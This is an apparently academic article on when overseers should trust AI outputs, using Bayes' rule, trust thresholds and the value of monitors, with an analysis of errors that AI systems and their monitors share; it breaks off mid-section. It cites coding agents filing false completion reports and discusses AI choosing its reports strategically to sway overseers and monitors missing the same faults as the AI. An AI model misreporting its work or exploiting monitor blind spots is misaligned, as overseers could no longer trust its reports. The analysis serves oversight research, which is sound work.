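# Combining an AI system's reports with independent monitoring to decide whether to trust its outputs

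## The overseer's problem

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe overseeing an AI system as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and then intervene or leave things alone. The loop can run over weeks, as when a hospital tracks whether a diagnostic tool is getting worse. In the smallest case, the overseer decides whether to rely on a single output. The overseer often has both the AI's own account of its work and the results of a separate check. Combining them is a problem in probability, and much of the mathematics is familiar from medicine, where doctors weigh test results against what they already believed about a patient.

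### The sequence of moves

An AI system produces an output that is either sound or faulty. The overseer (the person or organisation that decides whether to rely on the output) cannot see which. The AI then reports on its own output, for example by giving a recommendation or a confidence level, claiming success, or admitting a fault. After reading the report, the overseer may order a check from a monitor, a person or program separate from the AI that examines the output or how the AI produced it. The monitor either raises a flag or does not. Finally, the overseer accepts or rejects the output.

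AI coding agents, for example, edit files and run commands to finish a programming task, then write up what they did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 such write-ups from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session they examined, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the change never reached the pull request. "Sound" therefore has to mean that the output does what the overseer needs, since a true statement about tests can accompany a faulty output. The tests may also be weak. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents declare a request finished once their own tests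 pass, even when those tests miss a mistake.

The other familiar case is a diagnostic system whose output a doctor reads. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool examines head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist interprets the scan and can override the tool. The probability is the report, and the radiologist's own look at the images is the check. "Monitor" and "overseer" are names for roles, so one person can be both, as the radiologist is here.

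### From evidence to a belief

Before seeing the evidence, the overseer has a prior, the probability that an output of this kind is sound. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after seeing the evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the output is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. A prior of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4.

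Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how much more probable that evidence is if the output is sound than if it is faulty. To update, the overseer multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the report × likelihood ratio of the check result

To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Some evidence has a ratio close to 1. When Cuadron and Gupta asked coding agents whether a finished implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. If that accuracy were the same for correct and faulty code, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, and would raise a prior of 0.80 to only 0.82.

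Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the report and the check are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the output is sound, the report doesn't help predict what the check will find. If the AI and the monitor tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, this condition fails, and multiplying the ratios overstates how much a clean check adds to a favourable report.

The prior matters as much as the evidence. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cancers and correctly clears 93% of men without cancer, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10.3 in favour of cancer. For an 80-year-old man with a prior of 80%, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 4 to about 41, or a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves the probability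 below 5%. Similarly, when a monitor finds no problems in an AI's routine edit or in its difficult database migration, the overseer can reach very different probabilities that the work is sound, even if the monitor is equally good at checking both.

### The trust threshold

A posterior does not settle the decision until the overseer knows what the mistakes cost. Suppose that accepting a sound output gains G, accepting a faulty one loses H, and rejecting gives 0 either way. If p is the posterior, accepting yields on average

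pG − (1 − p)H

which is at least zero when p ≥ H/(G + H). That value is the trust threshold, the lowest posterior at which accepting is better than rejecting (at exactly the threshold the two are equal). In odds the condition is shorter still: accept when the posterior odds are at least H/G.

Doctors call this the treatment threshold. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975 to determine how probable a disease must be before treating it is better than not treating it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation with four payoffs, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who does or doesn't have the disease. The result, 1/(1 + B/H), is the same formula with B, the net benefit of treatment, in place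 of G.

The four-payoff version shows that G and H are both differences between payoffs. G is the payoff from accepting a sound output minus the payoff from rejecting it, so G is larger if rejection means that somebody has to redo good work. With G = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 0.90. If having to redo the work lowers the payoff from rejecting a sound output by 1, G becomes 2 and the threshold falls to about 0.82.

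Djulbegovic and colleagues also stress that the payoffs must not depend on the probability, an assumption that is easy to break. They object when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, because the harm is then counted twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. An overseer could make the same mistake by calling code faulty only when it causes an outage, and then setting H to the cost of an outage multiplied by the chance of one.

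The threshold is also a rule for the final decision, when the overseer can gather no more evidence. Until then, the overseer can run another check instead of accepting or rejecting the output. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that two thresholds separate these three actions in a model where the overseer first sees a score that takes few resources to produce and can then run a stronger check that takes more.

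### A running example

Suppose an AI's outputs are sound 80% of the time. It reports "sound" for 95% of its sound outputs and 60% of its faulty ones. The monitor flags 70% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, and its errors are conditionally independent of the AI's. The information structure consists of these probabilities and the order in which the overseer sees the evidence. The payoffs are G = 1 and H = 9, so the threshold is a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1.

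With no evidence, the overseer should reject the output, since the prior probability that it is sound, 0.80, is below the acceptance threshold of 0.90. The report "sound" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, about 1.58. It raises the odds from 4 to 6.33 and the posterior to 0.864, so the overseer should still reject. Although the AI is usually right, it also reports "sound" for 60% of its faulty outputs, and accepting one faulty output cancels the gain from accepting nine sound ones.

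Now the overseer runs a check. If it raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3, which raises the odds to 19 and the posterior to 0.95, enough to accept the output. If it raises a flag, the ratio is 0.10/0.70, or one seventh, which lowers the posterior to 0.475. Because one of the two results changes the decision, the check has a positive marginal value, which means it raises the expected payoff before subtracting its cost.

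Counting outputs may be easier than multiplying odds. Out of 1,000 outputs, the numbers come out like this:

| Evidence | Sound outputs | Faulty outputs | Posterior | Average payoff from accepting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | −1.00 | Reject |
| Report "sound" | 760 | 120 | 0.864 | −0.36 | Reject |
| Report "sound", no flag | 684 | 36 | 0.95 | +0.50 | Accept |
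| Report "sound", flag | 76 | 84 | 0.475 | −4.25 | Reject |
| Report "faulty" | 40 | 80 | 0.333 | −5.67 | Reject |

Even in the one row where accepting is right, 36 of the 720 outputs are faulty. If G and H are accurate, the threshold ensures that the gains cover the losses on average, but any given output may still be faulty.

The report "faulty" also moves the belief much further than the report "sound" does, since its ratio is 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the asymmetry. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample of 21 is small, but the direction is what one would expect from systems that rarely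 report faults they don't have.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a framework from the study of perception in which an observer must pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a fault. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The monitor in the running example has a hit rate of 70%, a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

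A monitor can raise its hit rate by getting better at telling faulty work from sound work, or by flagging more of both. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the standard terms to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well they can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to positions on a normal curve. For the example monitor, d′ is about 1.81. A monitor with the same d′ that flags more readily could catch 90% of faulty outputs but would also flag 30% of sound ones.

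The two monitors are equally able, but the same result from each leads to a different posterior. After a report of "sound", the posterior probability that the output is sound is 0.978 if the suspicious monitor raises no flag and 0.679 if it raises one. In the original example, the figures are 0.95 and 0.475. An overseer with a threshold of 0.90 would act the same way with either monitor, but an overseer with a threshold of 0.96 could accept the output only if the suspicious monitor checked it and raised no flag.

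A monitor's response bias can shift while its sensitivity stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, and varied how much the recommending assistant claimed to have verified. In the condition where review excerpts were not labelled by restaurant, monitors given no account of the assistant's steps missed 1.4% of errors and wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they missed no errors but wrongly rejected 60% of correct recommendations, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, this change is an improvement only if missing an error does more than about fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation. The monitors were always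 shown the evidence that exposed each error, so their near-perfect hit rates are probably a poor guide to how well they would catch faults that are hard to find.

Misses can have different causes. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. A radiologist might never see the earlier scan, overlook a faint shadow, or see the shadow and take it for an artefact. All three failures produce the same miss, so a single hit rate can't distinguish them. The framework also requires that the overseer have the authority and means to intervene, which the simple model assumes, because even a well-calculated posterior doesn't help a doctor who can't override the tool.

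### Fixed error rates and strategic reports

To do this calculation, the overseer needs to know the AI's error rates. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, study a related sequence in which an AI scores an item and a human may then label it at a cost. They assume that the AI's reports follow a fixed distribution for each true label, and they estimate that distribution from a pilot sample judged by both the AI and a human. They use this to test a claim about a whole population, such as the share of generated programs that are correct, and they assume the human label is always correct. An overseer judging single outputs could use the same kind of pilot sample just as well to estimate the AI's error rates.

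Rates measured in a pilot may not hold exactly for other work. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies of diagnostic tests in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, meaning that a larger share of people without the disease tested positive. In theory, specificity and prevalence should be unrelated.

Measured rates are still a better guide than the AI's stated confidence. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) distinguishes an AI's evidence, its recommendation and its self-reported confidence, and argues that trust should rest mainly on outside validation. Under Bayes' rule, "90% confident" is another report with its own likelihood ratio. An overseer with a threshold of 0.90 can't treat it as a posterior of 0.90 without first checking how often outputs with that label are sound.

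The analysis so far assumes that the AI is non-strategic, meaning that its reports are wrong at rates that don't depend on how the overseer uses them. A strategic AI chooses its reports for their effect on the overseer's decision, so the rates depend on the overseer's rule. If the AI in the running example reported "sound" every time, the likelihood ratio of that report would be 1 and the posterior would stay at 0.80. The overseer cannot tell from false claims alone whether the AI is strategic, because an honest error and a calculated one can look identical in the record. So an overseer who measured the 95% and 60% rates while requiring a clean check before every acceptance cannot assume that those rates would hold once a report of "sound" was enough for acceptance.

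## When a check adds to the report

As long as the error rates stay fixed, an overseer can work out how useful a check will be before running it. The check's usefulness depends on what the overseer has already learned from the report, and it can be very different from how well the monitor performs by itself.

### The marginal value of a check

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a person who already knows something, such as a doctor who has examined a patient, and who then receives a signal from an AI. For any signal S they define a value v(S), which is how much the expected loss falls if the person chooses the best action after seeing S instead of the best action without it. In payoffs, v(S) is the gain in expected payoff. It can't be negative, because the person can always ignore the signal. If H is the human's information and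 A is the AI's signal, the marginal value of A is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Nothing in this definition depends on which signal comes from a machine. With R for the AI's report and C for the result of a check, the marginal value of the check is

v(C | R) = v(R, C) − v(R)

and exchanging the letters gives the marginal value of the report to an overseer who already has the check. The definition is symmetric in form, but the two amounts are usually different.

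In the running example, an overseer who sees only the report rejects all 1,000 outputs, so v(R) = 0. An overseer who also has the check accepts the 720 outputs that the AI reports as sound and the monitor doesn't flag, for a net gain of 360, or 0.36 per output across all 1,000. The marginal value of the check is therefore 0.36. An overseer with only the check would accept all 780 unflagged outputs, 60 of them faulty, and gain 0.18 per output. The marginal value of the report is therefore 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, even though the report is worth nothing by itself.

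The 0.36 is an average over both possible reports, but an overseer who has already read the report needs the figure for that report. All of the gain comes from the 880 outputs that the AI calls sound, so the check is worth 360/880, or 0.409, when the AI reports "sound" and nothing when it reports "faulty".

These values assume that the overseer uses the evidence as well as possible. For squared error and similar losses, Amin and colleagues prove that the actual gain equals the marginal value minus a penalty for misusing the signal. The penalty can exceed the marginal value, for instance when people treat overlapping evidence as independent (correlation neglect).

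### Results that change the decision

If the overseer would take the same action after every possible result, the check has no decision value, however far the results move the posterior. The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the overseer's prior belief. Because the expected payoff from a fixed action is a linear function of belief, its average is the same with or without the check. For example, after the report "sound", accepting everything yields +0.50 on the 82% of outputs that the monitor doesn't flag and −4.25 on the 18% that it does. The average is −0.36, which is what accepting was worth before the check. The 0.409 comes from accepting unflagged outputs and rejecting flagged ones.

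After the AI reports that an output is faulty, the odds that the output is sound are 0.5. A clean check triples the odds to 1.5, a posterior probability of 0.60, and a flag lowers the probability to 0.067. The overseer rejects the output in both cases. Acceptance requires odds of 9, so a clean check would need a likelihood ratio of 18. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor would have to catch at least 95% of faulty outputs to reach that ratio.

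Suppose a quieter monitor replaces the original, flagging 30% of faulty outputs and 2% of sound ones. It is worse at telling the two apart (its d′ is about 1.53, against 1.81 for the original). After the report "sound", a clean result from the quieter monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 and raises the posterior from 0.864 to 0.899. A flag lowers it to 0.297. Both posteriors are below 0.90, so the overseer rejects the output either way, and the monitor has no value for this decision even though it is informative.

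The more accurate monitor is the wrong choice here. Among the 880 outputs that the AI calls sound, the quiet monitor is right 88.7% of the time and the original monitor 87.3%. Most of these outputs are in fact sound, so a monitor can score well by rarely flagging anything. One that never flagged anything would be right 86.4% of the time.

The quiet monitor's clean result leaves the posterior just short of the threshold. If the monitor flagged 32% of faulty outputs instead of 30%, a clean result would move the posterior past the threshold, and the check would be worth about 0.012. The check's value doesn't jump at the threshold, but improving the monitor adds nothing until a clean result moves the posterior that far.

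The value of zero also assumes that the overseer decides immediately after this one check. Suppose the overseer could use two quiet monitors whose errors are conditionally independent of each other and of the report. Two clean results would raise the posterior to 0.925, and the pair would be worth about 0.228, even though either monitor alone would be worth nothing.

### Complements and substitutes

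Economists call two signals complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. A report R and a check C are complements if v(C | R) is greater than v(C), or equivalently, if together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its stand-alone value can be any non-negative number. They illustrate the high end with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are conditionally independent, the probability is 83.1%. An AI that summarises an X-ray an expert has already read is at the low end. It could help a novice a great deal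 and still add almost nothing for the expert. So a monitor that scores better on a benchmark won't necessarily add more to the report, since it may have improved on faults that the report already exposes.

*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two signals complements or substitutes only if they behave that way in every decision problem. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) argues that this definition excludes most pairs. Two weather observations, for example, can be complements for one decision and substitutes for another.

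The running example is one of these mixed cases. The table varies only H, the loss from accepting a faulty output, and keeps the report, the original monitor and G = 1 unchanged. Values are per output, averaged over both reports.

| H | Trust threshold | Report alone | Check alone | Both | Check added to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.468 | 0.428 |
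| 5 | 0.833 | 0.160 | 0.420 | 0.504 | 0.344 |

Having the report makes the check worth more to the overseer when H is 9 or 6, but worth less when H is 5. The same report and monitor therefore become substitutes when H is 5.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains where the switch can happen by splitting the effect of one signal on the value of another into two parts. One is how far the first signal moves beliefs to where the second is more useful, and the other is how far the first signal settles the decision by itself. If no result of the first signal can change the decision, the settling part is zero and the signals cannot be substitutes. This happens at H = 9, where the overseer rejects after either report. At H = 5, the report "sound" is enough for acceptance, so it partly replaces the check.

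A signal that can change the decision can still be a complement, though. At H = 6, the report "sound" is just enough to make the overseer accept, but the gain is tiny and the two signals remain complements. Shah and colleagues also give an example with three states in which a signal that could never change the decision raises the value of another by a quarter. It makes one state unlikely, which leaves the overseer choosing between the two states that the other signal separates well.

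This means that "the report never changes what we do" is a poor reason for an overseer to discard the report. At H = 9, discarding it would halve the value of checking, because the overseer would then accept 60 outputs that the AI had called faulty, 24 of which are faulty.

### Blackwell's ordering

An overseer choosing a monitor for many kinds of work might want one that is better for all of them. The comparison is easy if, for example, a software bug loses half of the original monitor's flags at random. The degraded monitor flags 35% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. No overseer has a reason to prefer it, because anyone with the original could reproduce its results by tossing a coin to decide whether to discard each flag. In the running example, after the report "sound", the bug reduces the value of the check from 0.409 to 0.023.

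Economists call the degraded version a garbling of the original. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that adding noise to the first can produce the second (as restated in Wang, 2026, *Complementary Information Sources*). *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the resulting ranking as a partial order, which means that some pairs of sources are unranked.

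Neither the original monitor nor the quiet one is a garbling of the other. When there are only two states and each monitor has two results, one monitor is a garbling of another exactly when both of its likelihood ratios lie between the other's. The original monitor's ratios are 0.143 for a flag and 3 for a clean result, and the quiet monitor's are 0.067 and 1.4. The quiet monitor's flag is therefore stronger evidence against an output than either result from the original, and the original's clean result is stronger evidence in favour than either result from the quiet monitor.

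Each monitor must therefore be better for some overseer. With H = 9, the original monitor is worth 0.409 after the AI reports "sound", and the quiet monitor is worth nothing. An overseer who can easily fix faulty drafts might instead have G = 1 and H = 0.6, which gives a trust threshold of 0.375. This overseer accepts anything the AI calls sound unless there is strong evidence against it. A flag from the original monitor leaves the posterior at 0.475, which is still above the threshold, so the overseer accepts anyway and the monitor is worth nothing. A flag from the quiet monitor lowers the posterior to 0.297, so the overseer rejects. This makes the quiet monitor worth about 0.007, a small gain but enough to rule out any universal ranking of the two.

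An organisation that can keep two monitors doesn't need either one to work well for every decision. Wang studies a decision-maker who learns what the decision is before picking one source to consult. In an example with three states, one source reveals whether the true state is state 1, and the other reveals whether it is state 3. The benchmark consults one of these sources, chosen by coin toss, and discloses which. Each source alone does worse than the benchmark for some decisions, but a decision-maker who can choose between them never does. Wang proves more generally that a choice between two sources matches or beats a benchmark in every decision problem only if some fixed lottery between them, with the chosen source disclosed, is at least as good as the benchmark in Blackwell's sense.

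Blackwell's theorem compares monitors as if each were the overseer's only evidence. The ranking still holds when the overseer also has the AI's report if both monitors' results are conditionally independent of that report given the true state, but otherwise it can fail. A monitor that rereads the test log behind the report may be right more often than one that inspects the running program, yet give the overseer less new information. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, find the condition under which one signal is more valuable than another whatever the person's preferences and other signals. Every result of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine what the other signal would have shown. A complete test log meets this condition when the alternative is a pass/fail summary of the same run, but two separately built monitors rarely will.

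### Several kinds of fault

If an overseer wants to treat a security hole differently from a missed requirement, "faulty" is no longer a single state, and the test with two likelihood ratios doesn't cover this case. Liu (2026) proves a version that does in *Blackwell Boundaries*. One state is chosen as a reference. For each result of a monitor, the overseer divides the result's probability in each other state by its probability in the reference state, and these ratios are the coordinates of a point. If there are three states and the monitor has three possible results, its three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. The monitor is at least as good as a second monitor for every overseer exactly when all of the second monitor's points fall inside the triangle or on its edge.

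The same holds for any finite number of states, provided the first monitor has as many possible results as there are states and its points form the corresponding shape (a tetrahedron for four states). With two states the shape is an interval, which gives the earlier test. The theorem lets an overseer compare monitors from their error rates alone, without listing every decision they might be used for. It doesn't cover a first monitor with more possible results than states, which would exclude many monitors that return a detailed score.

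Liu also shows that a monitor can be worse than another at every diagnosis without being a garbling of it. Suppose that, with some probability, a monitor names the fault that is present, and otherwise emits a random label: "no fault" 10% of the time, "fault 1" 45% and "fault 2" 45%. Monitor X names fault 1 with probability 0.4 and fault 2 with probability 0.8. Monitor Y's probabilities are only 0.39 and 0.1, but Y is not a garbling of X.

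To imitate Y, someone with X would have to keep nearly all of X's "fault 1" labels, since Y is almost as good as X at diagnosing fault 1. They would also have to change about 39% of X's "fault 2" labels to "fault 1", since Y so often mislabels fault 2. But when nothing is wrong, this procedure would output "fault 1" at least 62% of the time, while Y does so only 45% of the time. Since the imitation is impossible, Blackwell's theorem implies that Y is worth more than X for some decision. An overseer who compares monitors fault by fault could miss this.

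### Bits and divergences

Mutual information measures how much a check reduces uncertainty about the state on average, in bits, without using payoffs. After the report "sound", a check by the original monitor provides about 0.159 bits about whether the output is sound, and a check by the quiet monitor provides about 0.078. The quiet monitor is therefore about half as informative as the original by this measure, although it is worth nothing to the overseer with H = 9.

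Bits measure a signal's value for decisions in one particular problem. Amin and colleagues show that a signal's value equals its mutual information when a person must state a probability and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. Any change in belief changes the best probability to state, so every informative signal has some value. An overseer who can only accept or reject has two actions, and many changes in belief don't change which one is better.

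A monitor can even provide more bits than another and be worth less. Liu gives an example in which an AI agent is equally likely to follow its instructions, deviate in one way, or deviate in another. Letting the agent continue is worth 2 if it is following instructions, auditing it is worth 1 if it is deviating, and any other combination is worth 0. Each monitor returns one of two results, and the table shows how often each returns the first.

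| | Following instructions | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Monitor Q | 50% | 40% | 73.3% |

P separates the states better than Q. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how easily results distinguish one state from another) is larger for every pair of states, in both directions, and it provides about 0.185 bits of information about the state, compared with 0.058 for Q. But P's results mostly distinguish one deviation from the other. After either result, the probability that the agent is following instructions is still one third, so P does not help the overseer choose between continuing and auditing. Q's results move that probability to 0.306 or 0.366. The overseer audits at 0.306 and continues at 0.366, which raises the average payoff from 0.667 to 0.711.

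Liu constructed the pair to refute a conjecture about samples of many results, and proved that P does not dominate Q at any sample size. This matters for monitoring over repeated tasks.

### Value for incentives

Overseers also use checks to influence how carefully someone works, and a check can help with this even if it never changes a decision to accept the work. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) studied a principal who hires an agent who dislikes effort and risk. The principal can't see how hard the agent works and has to base pay on imperfect evidence. Holmström showed that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

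Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a simple version in which the agent chooses high or low effort. If x is the observed outcome, the best payment s(x) that induces high effort satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of x under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay rises with the likelihood ratio f_H/f_L. The contract should also depend on a second signal y if and only if y adds information about the agent's effort once x is known. Holmström calls this the informativeness principle. Even a small change in the likelihood ratio changes the payment, because the formula has no trust threshold.

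Suppose the agent is a small firm that supplies AI outputs, and its outputs are more often sound when it takes care. The overseer has the AI's report and the quiet monitor's result, but never learns for certain which outputs were sound. A clean result is some evidence that the firm took care, so the overseer can improve the contract by making payment depend on the result. With H = 9, however, the same result would never change whether the overseer accepts an output.

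The evidence also serves a different purpose. Holmström points out that the principal in his model already knows the agent will choose high effort, because the contract makes that the agent's best choice. The principal therefore learns nothing about effort from the outcome. The signal is useful because the agent knows in advance that pay will depend on it.

According to *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), Gjesdal and also Grossman and Hart showed in the early 1980s that an information structure that is better than another in Blackwell's sense also makes incentives cheaper to provide. Holmström's own condition depends on a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a replacement condition that also allows for large changes.

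Evidence can also be useful for a decision but not for incentives. In Holmström's insurance example, precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much is stolen. The size of the loss therefore adds no information about precautions beyond the fact that a break-in happened, so the insured person should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. A monitor's flag can be redundant in the same way. If the overseer eventually learns whether each output was sound, and the flag depends only on the output's soundness, the flag adds no information about the firm's care. It should then have no effect on the firm's pay, even though the overseer needed it to decide whether to accept the output.

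## Errors shared by the AI and its monitor

The running example assumes conditional independence, so the monitor catches 70% of faulty outputs whether or not the AI has admitted the fault. This assumption is doubtful because a task that confuses the AI may also confuse the monitor, particularly if both are language models trained on much the same text. The faulty outputs that the AI reports as sound would then tend to be the ones that the monitor misses.

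### Misreported faults

Of the 200 faulty outputs in the running example, the AI reports 80 as faulty and 120 as sound. The overseer would reject the 80 even without a monitor, so the monitor is useful mainly for catching the 120.

Suppose the monitor catches all 80 admitted faults but only 60 of the 120 misreported ones. Its overall detection rate is still 140 out of 200, or 70%. Among the 880 outputs that the AI calls sound, the monitor now passes 60 faulty ones instead of 36, along with the same 684 sound ones, because the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. Accepting the outputs that pass gains 684 − 9 × 60 = 144. Averaged over the 880, the check is worth 0.164 per output, down from 0.409.

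The table shows this case and some others. The last two columns apply after the AI reports "sound".

| Overall detection | Admitted faults caught | Misreported faults caught | Posterior if no flag | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.950 | 0.409 |
| 70% | 100% | 50% | 0.919 | 0.164 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.934 | 0.286 |
| 60% | 100% | 33% | 0.895 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 80% | 0.966 | 0.532 |

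With H = 9, the losses from 76 missed faults cancel the gain of 684, so the monitor must catch more than 44 of the 120 faults, or about 37%, to do better than break even. A monitor with 70% overall detection always does, because even if it catches every admitted fault, it must catch 60 others to reach 140. A monitor with 60% overall detection might not. Its value after the AI reports "sound" can be anywhere from zero to 0.286, the figure under independence, depending on how far its errors overlap with the AI's.

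Dependence can also help the overseer. The monitor in the last row detects a smaller share of faults overall than the original, but it is more useful because it catches more of the faults that the AI misreports.

Shared errors can also reduce the value of the AI's report. If the monitor catches every fault the AI reports, any output that the AI calls faulty but the monitor passes must be sound, and the overseer should accept it. In the second row of the table, the overseer therefore accepts everything the monitor passes, whatever the AI reports, so the marginal value of the report falls from 0.18 to zero.

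### Correlation neglect

An overseer commits correlation neglect if they know only the overall rates and multiply the likelihood ratios as if the errors were independent. In the second row, this overseer would assign an unflagged output a 0.95 probability of being sound, but the correct probability is 0.919. Both are above the threshold of 0.90, so the mistake does not change the decision in this case.

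It does lead to a loss in the fourth row, where the neglectful overseer calculates a posterior of 0.934 and accepts the outputs, but the true posterior is 0.895. The 764 accepted outputs include 80 faulty ones, for a total loss of 36, or about 0.041 for each output that the AI called sound. Without the monitor, the overseer would have rejected them all and lost nothing.

Amin and colleagues work out when this happens in a model where a person estimates a number and the loss is the squared error. The prior has precision τ₀, the person's own information has precision τ_H, and a second source has precision τ_A (precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better). Both sources draw on a common pool of cues. The overlap λ is the share of the second source's cues that the person already has. If the person treats the sources as independent, the expected loss is

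1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the second source, the loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Amin and colleagues find that when λ is below one half, the second source helps however weak it is. When λ is above one half, it helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker source increases the loss.

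In their model the second source is an AI, but the algebra is the same if the person has read the AI's report and the second source is a monitor. If the prior and the report each have a precision of 1 (τ₀ = τ_H = 1) and the overlap is 0.7, the report alone gives a loss of 0.5. Adding a monitor with a precision of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.512 for someone who ignores the overlap and lowers it to 0.486 for someone who allows for it. Someone who ignores the overlap benefits only if the monitor's precision is above 0.8.

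### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement on right answers is little evidence of shared errors, since accurate models agree on those anyway. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

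A monitoring model that judges answers using its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers against its own, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy more carefully. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could have remained:

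κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

The agreement measure is 0 when the models are independent and 1 when they agree completely. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

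They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for company and, where they had the data, architecture. If this pattern continues, replacing both the AI and its monitor with better models would reduce the number of faults but could leave a larger share of them undetected. Both groups measured similarity with multiple-choice tests, and neither can explain why the errors become more similar.

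Newer work looks at panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

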